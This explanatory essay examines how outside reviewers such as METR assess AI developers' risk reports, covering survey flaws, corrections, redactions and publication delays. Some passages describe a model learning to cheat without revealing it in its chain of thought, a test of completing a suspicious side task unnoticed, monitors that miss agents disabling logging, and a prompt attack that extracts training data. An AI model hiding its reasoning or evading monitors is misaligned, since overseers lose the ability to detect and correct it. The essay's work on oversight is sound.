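The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees would have ticked that box whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%, and Anthropic would have published the same sentence in either case. At 45%, however, its staff would have thought the model almost as likely as not to be able to replace a junior colleague. METR graded this a significant issue because the answers were compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%.

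The number of employees who agreed doesn't lower the probability, because they were all estimating the same thing. The average of 16 estimates of 45% is still 45%. Multiplying the figures would make sense if an accident required 16 independent safeguards to fail and each had a 45% chance of failing. The chance of an accident would then be 0.45 to the 16th power, or about three in a million.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. Replacing one entry-level researcher is much easier than automating a whole field of research, and a catastrophe would require still more. If the probability of replacing the researcher is below 50%, the probability of a catastrophe must be lower. But the survey doesn't show how much lower, so it doesn't support calling the probability "very low".

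METR also doubted that full automation was the right thing to rule out. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously and bring many of the dangers that Anthropic had described.

Some of this would be easy to fix. METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting employees write in any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. Better answer options would not make employees good forecasters, though. METR doubted their forecasts because of its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and it was especially sceptical when people who had barely used a model guessed the most it could do.

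### From the first document to publication

The review took nine weeks:

- **6 March:** Anthropic gave a small team at METR a non-public document with some of the evidence behind the report. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.
- **25 March:** METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements.
- **14 April:** METR sent a draft of the review.
- **27 April:** METR sent two finished versions. The original review dealt with the Risk Report as it stood that day, and the updated review dealt with the report as METR expected it to look once Anthropic had made some corrections.
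- **8 May:** METR published both.

Anthropic, which at the time still had a veto, removed nothing from either version.

The two versions differ very little. In the updated review, METR dropped the significant issue about the missing answer and a minor one about a missing word. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic had left that word out of the Risk Report. An employee might doubt that modest improvements would be enough but think that large ones would be, so the omission made the result sound more reassuring than it was.

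The small change reverses one of METR's main findings. In the original review's summary, METR reports a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR reports no issues with the presentation in the updated summary, and notes in a footnote that this assumes Anthropic will correct the sentence. If METR had published only the updated review, a hurried reader would have concluded that Anthropic had described its survey accurately from the start.

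In its post of 8 May, METR recommended that people read the original version, because it assesses the report as METR first received it. The updated version is still useful for showing readers of a corrected Risk Report which criticisms would still apply. Most would, since four significant issues and three minor ones remain, including everything METR wrote about the coarse answers and the forecasting ability of employees. Anthropic could quickly correct a sentence, but it would have to run another survey to get more precise answers.

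### Accepting the conclusion but not the evidence

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Some of that evidence did not exist in February. By late April, the public had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for months. Anthropic had also privately sent METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful, but not enough on its own.

METR was less sure that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough reason to consider the risk low. When asked about this step in the argument, it marked its view as "uncertain".

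The distinction between conclusion and evidence matters for the next model. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public has spent months using it, and a model that stays inside the company never gets that test. When making these decisions, the developer has only the sort of evidence that METR found inadequate. If METR had only said that it agreed with Anthropic, Anthropic would have had little reason to improve its survey, and readers might have accepted the same argument about a more capable model.

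### Did Anthropic correct the sentence?

It is unclear whether Anthropic ever made the change. The February edition of the Risk Report contains the original sentence, without the word "modest", and no revised edition seems to have appeared. METR's post still describes the change as something METR expects, so its updated review may cover a version that does not exist yet. METR promised to publish a further review if the new text materially affected its opinions. Its list of publications includes no such review, but the same would be true if Anthropic had made exactly the changes METR expected.

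Anthropic corrects other documents in public. Its *System Card* (2026) for the same model opens with a dated list of changes. On 10 February, for example, the company lowered one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also corrected the wording of a past commitment it had misquoted. Anthropic could have added a one-line entry about the survey to this list.

Anthropic later corrected a different part of the February report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the company discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had failed to consider them in February and raised its assessment of the February risk from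 "very low" to "low".

That correction was candid and concerned something far more serious than one survey answer. But it appeared six months after the original, in another long document, so people who go back to the February report will not see it unless they know about the August one.

In August, Anthropic had one of its own Claude models compare a draft of the risk report with the company's internal records. The model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and wrote that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. It published the draft with the criticisms attached. Unlike a silent correction, this let readers see the problem, but they had to judge for themselves how far to discount the section.

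### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its pilot sabotage report on 20 August 2025, and METR's review is dated 28 October. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR notes that some of the remaining issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have been removed. Anthropic had also addressed points that METR raised in conversation or in other messages, which may never have been included in these counts.

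METR does not list the issues that disappeared. Readers can tell that the report improved a good deal in two months, but they can't tell most of what was wrong with it before.

METR does describe one correction at length. It concerned the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which developers monitor for signs of bad intentions. Training can make the chain of thought less trustworthy. Suppose a model loses reward whenever it writes that it is going to cheat on a test. It may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without writing about it, and in either case its chain of thought would not mention cheating.

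In its assurance checklist, METR had asked Anthropic about training pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about how it had handled such pressure in three models, including Claude Opus 4.

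Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic had tried to mislead anyone. Training a large model involves many teams and decisions, and the first answer may have been an honest guess. METR found the error because it asked for the facts behind a short answer. A reviewer who had accepted the completed checklist would have published a false assumption under an outside organisation's name.

METR's second way of checking the answers was to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic allowed this and asked for volunteers on its internal Slack. METR completed only one interview before finishing the review, which is a weak check on a company of that size. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

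The correction also strengthened METR's own criticism. Anthropic had argued that a model could hardly hide bad motives without reasoning about them in writing, where a monitor would catch it. METR replied that the model might hide them naturally, or might have learned to in training, particularly if there had been pressure on the chain of thought. METR kept this as one of the three significant issues in the published review.

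### What readers lose when corrections are private

In the pilot, private correction worked well for readers of the final report, who never saw the mistaken claim about training pressure and so could not rely on it. The process also protects developers from mistaken public criticism. In the March 2026 review, METR first objected that Anthropic could have checked whether its model reasons openly about cheating when it cheats on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally does, and METR withdrew the objection.

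The disadvantage of private correction is that readers don't see the developer's track record. Suppose one company's draft has 23 problems when it reaches the reviewer and another's has two. If both companies fix everything, the published reports look equally reliable. But the first company's next report may have no outside reviewer, and then it would be very useful for readers to know how many problems the last draft had. Private correction also lets a developer be careless with little damage to its reputation, since the reviewer will catch some of the mistakes.

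METR began publishing pairs of reviews in March 2026, five months after the pilot. The first pair covered two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6: the one Anthropic sent to METR on 11 February and the one it had revised by 3 March. METR (2026) recommended the review of the earlier version in the accompanying post. The review of the revised version lists the two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped because of Anthropic's revisions, and quotes the sentence METR had objected to for most of them, which is far more informative than the totals from the pilot. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had based its central argument on the idea that misalignment would mainly come from reinforcement learning, when earlier stages of training could plausibly cause it as well.

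METR also labelled issues that Anthropic had resolved by private correspondence, so readers know that METR found Anthropic's answers convincing, even though those answers never appeared in Anthropic's report.

Some private answers made the report look worse. One of Anthropic's tests measured whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had mistakes nobody had caught. Without METR's review, readers would have had no reason to change their views in either respect.

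The two May reviews were a weaker version of the same practice. METR had Anthropic's revised text when it wrote the second review in March, but in May it gave Anthropic credit for changes that it only expected and that may never have been made. The original review protects readers in that situation because it describes the report they could download. It would be safer still to hold back the updated review until the developer has published its corrections.

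Even the original is not a complete record. By 27 April, Anthropic had been in possession of METR's list of disagreements for a month and a draft of the review for almost two weeks. If Anthropic persuaded METR to drop something in that time, it may appear in neither version. A dated log of every issue the reviewer raised, and how each one ended, would show what was dropped. But the log would be harder to publish, since some entries would reveal confidential information. A developer might also be less willing to answer questions frankly if every answer went on the record.

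## Redactions and public summaries

Some facts may have to stay secret even after a developer and a reviewer have agreed on them. The reviewer then has to tell readers, who will see only part of the evidence, how much is missing.

### One finding in three forms

Suppose a developer uses a program to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour, and reports that the monitor catches 97% of attempts to switch off logging. A reviewer who has read the test records thinks this figure is misleading. What she can publish depends on what the developer redacts.

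| Form | What the reviewer publishes (invented) |
|---|---|
| Full | "The monitor caught 194 of 200 staged attempts. But 180 of the 200 used the same command, and it caught all of those. It caught only 14 of the other 20. The 97% figure overstates how well the monitor would do against an agent that tried something else." |
| Redacted | "The monitor caught 97% of [number removed] staged attempts. Most used the same command. It did much worse on the rest [figures removed]. The 97% figure overstates how well the monitor would do against an agent that tried something else." |
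| Conclusion only | "The developer overstates how well its monitor works. We cannot publish our reasons." |

Readers with the full text can calculate that 14 out of 20 is 70%. They can also dispute the reviewer's criticism. Twenty attempts is a small sample, so the monitor's true success rate on unusual commands could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. And if real agents nearly always use the common command, 97% may be a fair description.

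With the redacted text, he can still follow the reasoning, which is sound as far as it goes, because a test that consists mostly of one command can't reveal much about others. But he can't tell whether "much worse" means 85% or 20%, or whether the reviewer relied on 20 attempts or 2,000. If he has only the conclusion, he can check only the reviewer's reputation.

The redacted text and the bare conclusion are both public summaries, meaning published accounts of a reviewer's conclusions that leave out some of the evidence. A careless summary can also misrepresent those conclusions, which is worse than leaving out evidence. For example, if the developer cut everything after the first sentence of the full text, the reviewer would appear to endorse the 97% figure.

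### The redaction statement

A reviewer can publish a redaction statement to disclose whether the developer removed anything and whether it mattered to the conclusions. METR puts this statement at the top of its reports. The statement is qualified if anything important to the conclusions is missing, and unqualified otherwise. Auditors use the same terms for their opinions on company accounts.

Even when a report has an unqualified statement, the developer may have removed quite a lot from it. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had left out details of the assurance checklist that OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may be true, but another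 researcher might have wanted the longer extracts to study a different question.

METR stated in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that no removed information was important to its conclusions, apart from the cuts it noted in the text. It also left out interesting details without a note, and it did not qualify the statement to account for them. Deciding which cuts matter is hard because a reviewer who has seen all the evidence can't easily tell how convincing the rest will look to someone who hasn't.

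### Four questions about a developer's own redactions

Developers also redact their own reports before publishing them. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report both with and without the redactions and asked METR to comment on them in public. METR answered four questions:

- Scope: what kind of information did the developer remove, and how much of it?
- Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons the developer gives in public?
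- Balance: do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: does any of the missing information bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

METR found the cuts relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of some internal research. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers knew that the unmarked passages were complete.

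Anthropic had said it redacted material to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that at least one of these reasons applied to everything Anthropic had removed. It also found the balance reasonable, because it thought publishing the missing details would have done little for transparency or safety, or might even have done harm.

Two of Anthropic's redactions removed material information. One removed its evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which METR needed to judge what Opus 4 could do. The other removed its account of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed to judge whether the report applied to Opus 4.1 at all. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had cut. In the final version, Anthropic added some details about Opus 4.1 and disclosed that it had given METR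 an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. METR still thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate itself. A redaction can therefore be justified and still remove information that readers need, and a summary can restore some of it.

The four questions apply only to text that the developer has written and then removed. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. A developer can therefore avoid questions about its redactions by never including the sensitive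 evidence in the report.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the hardest case so far. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Nearly all the evidence was about how Anthropic trains its models, which is what the company least wants its competitors to know.

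METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

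Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, but it told readers that the planned check had been dropped.

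METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and a result that can be graded, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed with this, but not everyone. The published estimates show how uncertain it is:

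| Question | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks, compared with the earlier period? | About 2 times as fast | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| How fast is Anthropic's benchmark index rising, compared with the earlier period? | 1.9 times as fast | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; between 1.1 and 2.9 under other methods of analysis |
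| What is the figure if models from all developers are included? | 1.4 times as fast | Two competing explanations for the lower figure |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | A guess that METR calls substantially uncertain |

The index in the second row, the AECI, is Anthropic's version of a score that the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic's models made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

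METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The unreleased models' scores were an important part of what METR could publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. Mowshowitz adds that they raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7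 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it wrote at the top of the assessment that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even listing the redactions was difficult, because METR could not describe some of them clearly without revealing the redacted information.

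So the evidence readers can see is not the evidence that most persuaded METR. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to make public. That is probably right, and it means that an economist who shows that the index is a poor measure has refuted the published argument but may not have addressed METR's real reasons.

Readers can check some conclusions better than others. For the rise in benchmark scores, they have figures, an interval and the results of alternative methods, which is close to what the full text provides in the invented example. For the claim that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, they have little more than the conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra works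 at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks behind the finding that no clear bottleneck will stop progress from accelerating further.

Some of the unredacted evidence is weak. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji, and on average they said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher said that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI, so METR's figure of 80% depends on how it weighed evidence that readers can't see.

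### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The review covered the sentence that Anthropic had worded more confidently in public than in private. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

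The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it in its own safety policy. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when its models' overall capabilities are improving, or expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs. Readers who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had not reached that threshold.

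Brinsa reports that METR, which had calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from two, so an unqualified "less than two" hides the uncertainty. If the error in such an estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is probably optimistic, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 46%.

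In Anthropic's defence, it also wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. If so, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was lower than 46%, and "not yet" fairly described what the company believed, though it gave a poor sense of how sure the company was.

METR's estimate for October, about two, does not prove the August sentence wrong, because it covers a later period and includes causes other than AI, such as hiring. Its baseline is also Anthropic's own record from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate.

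METR could tell the public that the private version was less certain, give the figure of 1.97, and say which wording it would have preferred. It could also publish its own verdict that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold but that the risk from them was low. Readers can compare the two sentences themselves, but they would need the private figures to repeat the calculation.

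Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from this review too, but it left the criticism in. That is some evidence that the company was protecting technical secrets, not just deleting whatever embarrassed it. But the discrepancy became public only in November, almost three months after METR's team arrived.

The week METR published its report, Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

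### What readers did with the published numbers

Readers can build on a conclusion they cannot check. Cotra used METR's figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Better models come from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. If computing power and algorithms had each supplied half of the earlier growth, for example, progress in algorithms would have to triple. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

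Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumed that computing power matters about as much as labour, in which case labour has to rise by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raised the rough estimate to ten times.

This argument is clear, and anyone can dispute its assumptions. But it magnifies the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If computing power and algorithms had each supplied half of the growth, and we leave out the allowance for harder ideas, a true acceleration of 1.3 means that algorithms are improving 1.6 times as fast and labour has risen only about 2.6 times. A true acceleration of 3 means that labour has risen 25 times. METR would not be surprised by either 1.3 or 3, and most of the evidence that might narrow the range is in the part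 Anthropic removed.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied even more heavily on the published conclusions. They are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. From METR's estimates, they calculated that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They wrote that this speedup followed if METR was right, and neither they nor their readers can check METR's figure of 80%.

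Journalists had to shorten the result further. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. It omits the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR considers the link between benchmark scores and broader real-world ability uncertain. Since most people will read only one sentence, reviewers should probably put the most important qualification in it.

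### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended them on X. Brinsa quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. In its October announcement, Anthropic had already named compute and training information as examples of what it would not publish.

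The argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up would increase the danger METR was there to measure. But Anthropic also profits from keeping those methods to itself. An outsider can't tell which motive lay behind a particular redaction, since a company that cared only about its commercial lead would remove much the same material and could give the same explanation.

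METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. In the 2025 pilot it had found the balance between secrecy and transparency reasonable, but this time it wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Bot Mutiny reports that METR also warned readers that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz, who had no such access to lose, would have preferred fewer redactions but would accept them if METR could not otherwise have published the report.

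### Cotra's argument for open evidence

Cotra had argued against this kind of secrecy on 25 September, before METR finished its work. An auditor normally compares a company's claims with an agreed standard. If the standard is good and the auditor is honest, the public can accept the verdict without seeing every document. Research on loss of control has no settled standards, so nobody can check a company's claims in this way. Cotra thinks the field lacks concrete evidence most of all, and that outside reviewers should therefore act like scientists and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust a reviewer not to lie, but they would no longer have to rely on its interpretation of difficult evidence.

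Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could copy one another's safety practices and find out whether they work. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn mostly from what others publish.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do.
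- The public could judge the evaluators. A company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one, because a weak investigation would show in its methods and evidence.

Cotra accepts that reviewers can never publish everything, because their time is limited and companies have intellectual property to protect. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks this still came close enough to the ideal that a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as METR could.

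The November assessment fell well short of that, partly because of its subject. Cotra wants competitors to learn from what reviewers publish, but Anthropic removed information because competitors could learn from it. These aims are easy to reconcile when the evidence is about a safeguard. If rivals copied Anthropic's monitoring system, Anthropic would lose little and everyone would be safer. Evidence about the pace of research is different, because a detailed explanation of why Anthropic is moving faster would help its rivals speed up too.

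That is a good reason to keep training methods out of a public report, but a weaker reason for readers to accept METR's interpretation of them. METR has acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and Cotra thinks nobody should have to rely on one group's opinion in that situation. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report, but members of Congress would find the evidence just as hard to interpret and would need specialists to help them.

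A second team of researchers could read the private report under the same duty of confidence and publish only whether they would have reached METR's conclusions and where they disagreed. Competitors would learn nothing about training from this. It would not give companies the shared evidence they need to develop standards, but it would show the public whether another competent group reached the same conclusions from the same material.

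## Delayed publication

Even an unredacted review is of limited use if it appears after people have acted on the claims it criticises. A right to delay lets the developer postpone a review for a time, after which the reviewer may publish it even if the developer has never replied. Under a veto, the reviewer cannot publish until the developer agrees, so a developer that never replies blocks the review.

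That is true only if the delay has an end date. Two invented clauses illustrate the difference. The first lets the developer postpone a review once, by up to 30 days, to repair a safeguard, and the reviewer may publish on day 31 whether or not the repair is finished. The second lets the developer postpone a review "until it has addressed the findings". The second clause is in practice a veto, although it sounds more reasonable because it ties the delay to a purpose. The developer decides when it has addressed the findings, so it can delay publication until nobody uses the model any more.

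A fixed review period can also become open-ended if each revised draft restarts it. If the period is 30 days and the reviewer has to revise three times, the developer can hold the text for 120 days without breaking the contract.

### OpenAI's right to ask for a delay

In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside safety assessments. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles would give developers time to fix problems before findings are published. Two months later, OpenAI included a right to request publication delays in its agreements with four embedded evaluators. Its announcement calls these delays "responsible disclosure periods", a phrase from software security.

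A right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, as long as the evaluator can refuse. Transluce says that OpenAI will receive its report before release, but does not say how many days before. If the two sides disagree about a condition of the work, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce does not say that the committee could order OpenAI to let it publish a report.

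Another of Transluce's terms may cause a much longer delay. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If OpenAI later releases the model, Transluce may be able to publish the results, though its announcement doesn't promise this. If OpenAI never releases it, the public will never see them. OpenAI therefore controls how long the delay lasts. The contract clauses that OpenAI published in 2025 have a similar effect.

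METR sped up publication of its Frontier Risk Report by giving the four developers only a week with the draft. It also designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, independently of product launches, so a developer could not delay it by delaying a release.

### How long criticism has taken to appear

Published dates show how old a model or claim was by the time outsiders could read a review of it.

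| Review | Starting date | Publication | Gap | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss | 5 August 2025, release of gpt-oss | 23 October 2025 | 79 days | OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August |
| METR on Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | 22 May 2025, release of Claude Opus 4 | 28 October 2025 | 159 days | Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September |
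| METR on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report | 15 July 2026, the date of the models under review | 5 November 2026 | 113 days | METR had finished assessing Anthropic's pace in October |

These gaps include the time METR needed to do the work, so they do not measure how long any developer delayed a review. They do show that another 90 days would often be long relative to a model's lifespan.

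METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss after retraining it. METR found that OpenAI had fully implemented 8 of its 17 recommendations, including five of the six most urgent. OpenAI had only partly implemented the sixth, which called for clear criteria for classifying a model as high-risk. It had set risk thresholds in advance but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. METR's text went through a publication review before it came out.

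Anyone could download gpt-oss from the first day, and OpenAI could not recall it. People deciding in September whether to trust OpenAI's estimate could not yet read METR's criticism of the thresholds. They could read OpenAI's own account of some of the reviewers' recommendations in its paper and system card, including which ones it adopted and why it rejected others.

The gap in the second case was twice as long but probably did less harm. Anthropic published its pilot report together with METR's review, so nobody spent months relying on the report without the criticism.

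In the third and more worrying case, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and the public learned this just over 16 weeks later. METR could hardly have said so in July, since its team started work in August, but an early warning loses much of its value in 16 weeks. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk from AI even over months. If so, the safety claim a reviewer criticises can be out of date by the time the criticism is published a few months later.

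Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026, about 180 days apart. If a reviewer had found an error on the day the February report came out and waited 90 days to publish it, readers would have lacked the correction for half the time that report was current.

### Deadlines in software security

The best-known rules on delay are those for coordinated disclosure in software security. A researcher who finds a bug tells the maker privately, waits for a fixed period and then publishes.

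Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown bugs in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a bug. Under the rules it adopted in 2021, if the maker issues a fix in that time, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, although a maker that is nearly ready can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the bug, the maker has seven days.

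The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and software makers, has a shorter default. It publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier or later in unusual circumstances, such as active attacks or a flaw that requires a change to a technical standard.

Waiting to publish can be worthwhile. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif had found one of the flaws with the help of an OpenAI model. The group disclosed the flaws only after PHP's maintainers had written fixes and companies such as Cloudflare had prepared protections. Publishing on the first day would have let attackers target any site that used PHP before a fix was available. But another company,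 Wiz, had discovered the same flaws independently. Criminals could have done so too, which is why researchers limit how long software makers can take.

Researchers have also applied the 90-day rule to an AI model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

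OpenAI is more flexible when it is the one reporting. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers bugs it finds in other people's software. OpenAI said when it introduced the policy that it would leave timelines open-ended by default. Open-ended timelines are considerate towards volunteer maintainers, who may be getting more reports from AI tools than they can handle. They would be a poor model for reviews of OpenAI, because in the security case OpenAI, as the finder, still decides when to stop waiting.

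### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Contracts for industry-funded medical trials commonly give the sponsor 30 to 60 days to comment on a paper before publication, and often extra time to file a patent, since publication can destroy the right to one. The sponsor can object, but the researcher can publish when the time is up.

Universities learned to insist on this partly from the case of Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, paid Dong to compare it with three cheaper versions. The contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. Boots Pharmaceuticals then took over Flint. By the end of 1990, Dong's results from 22 patients showed that the four drugs were equivalent.

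Boots spent the next few years attacking the study. The university looked into the complaints and found only minor problems. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted the paper and planned to print it on 25 January 1995. But Boots invoked the contract, and the university's lawyers told Dong they could not defend her if the company sued. She withdrew the paper less than two weeks before publication. Boots employees then published their own analysis of her data, which reached the opposite conclusion.

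The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1996, and the US Food and Drug Administration also pressured the company. Boots's successor, Knoll, gave in, and the medical journal printed Dong's paper on 16 April 1997.

Dong and her co-authors estimated that Americans could save $356 million a year by switching to the cheaper drugs. The paper appeared 812 days after its original date, a delay that cost patients and insurers up to about $790 million. The true figure was surely lower, because many people would not have switched at once, but even a tenth of the maximum would be far more than the study cost.

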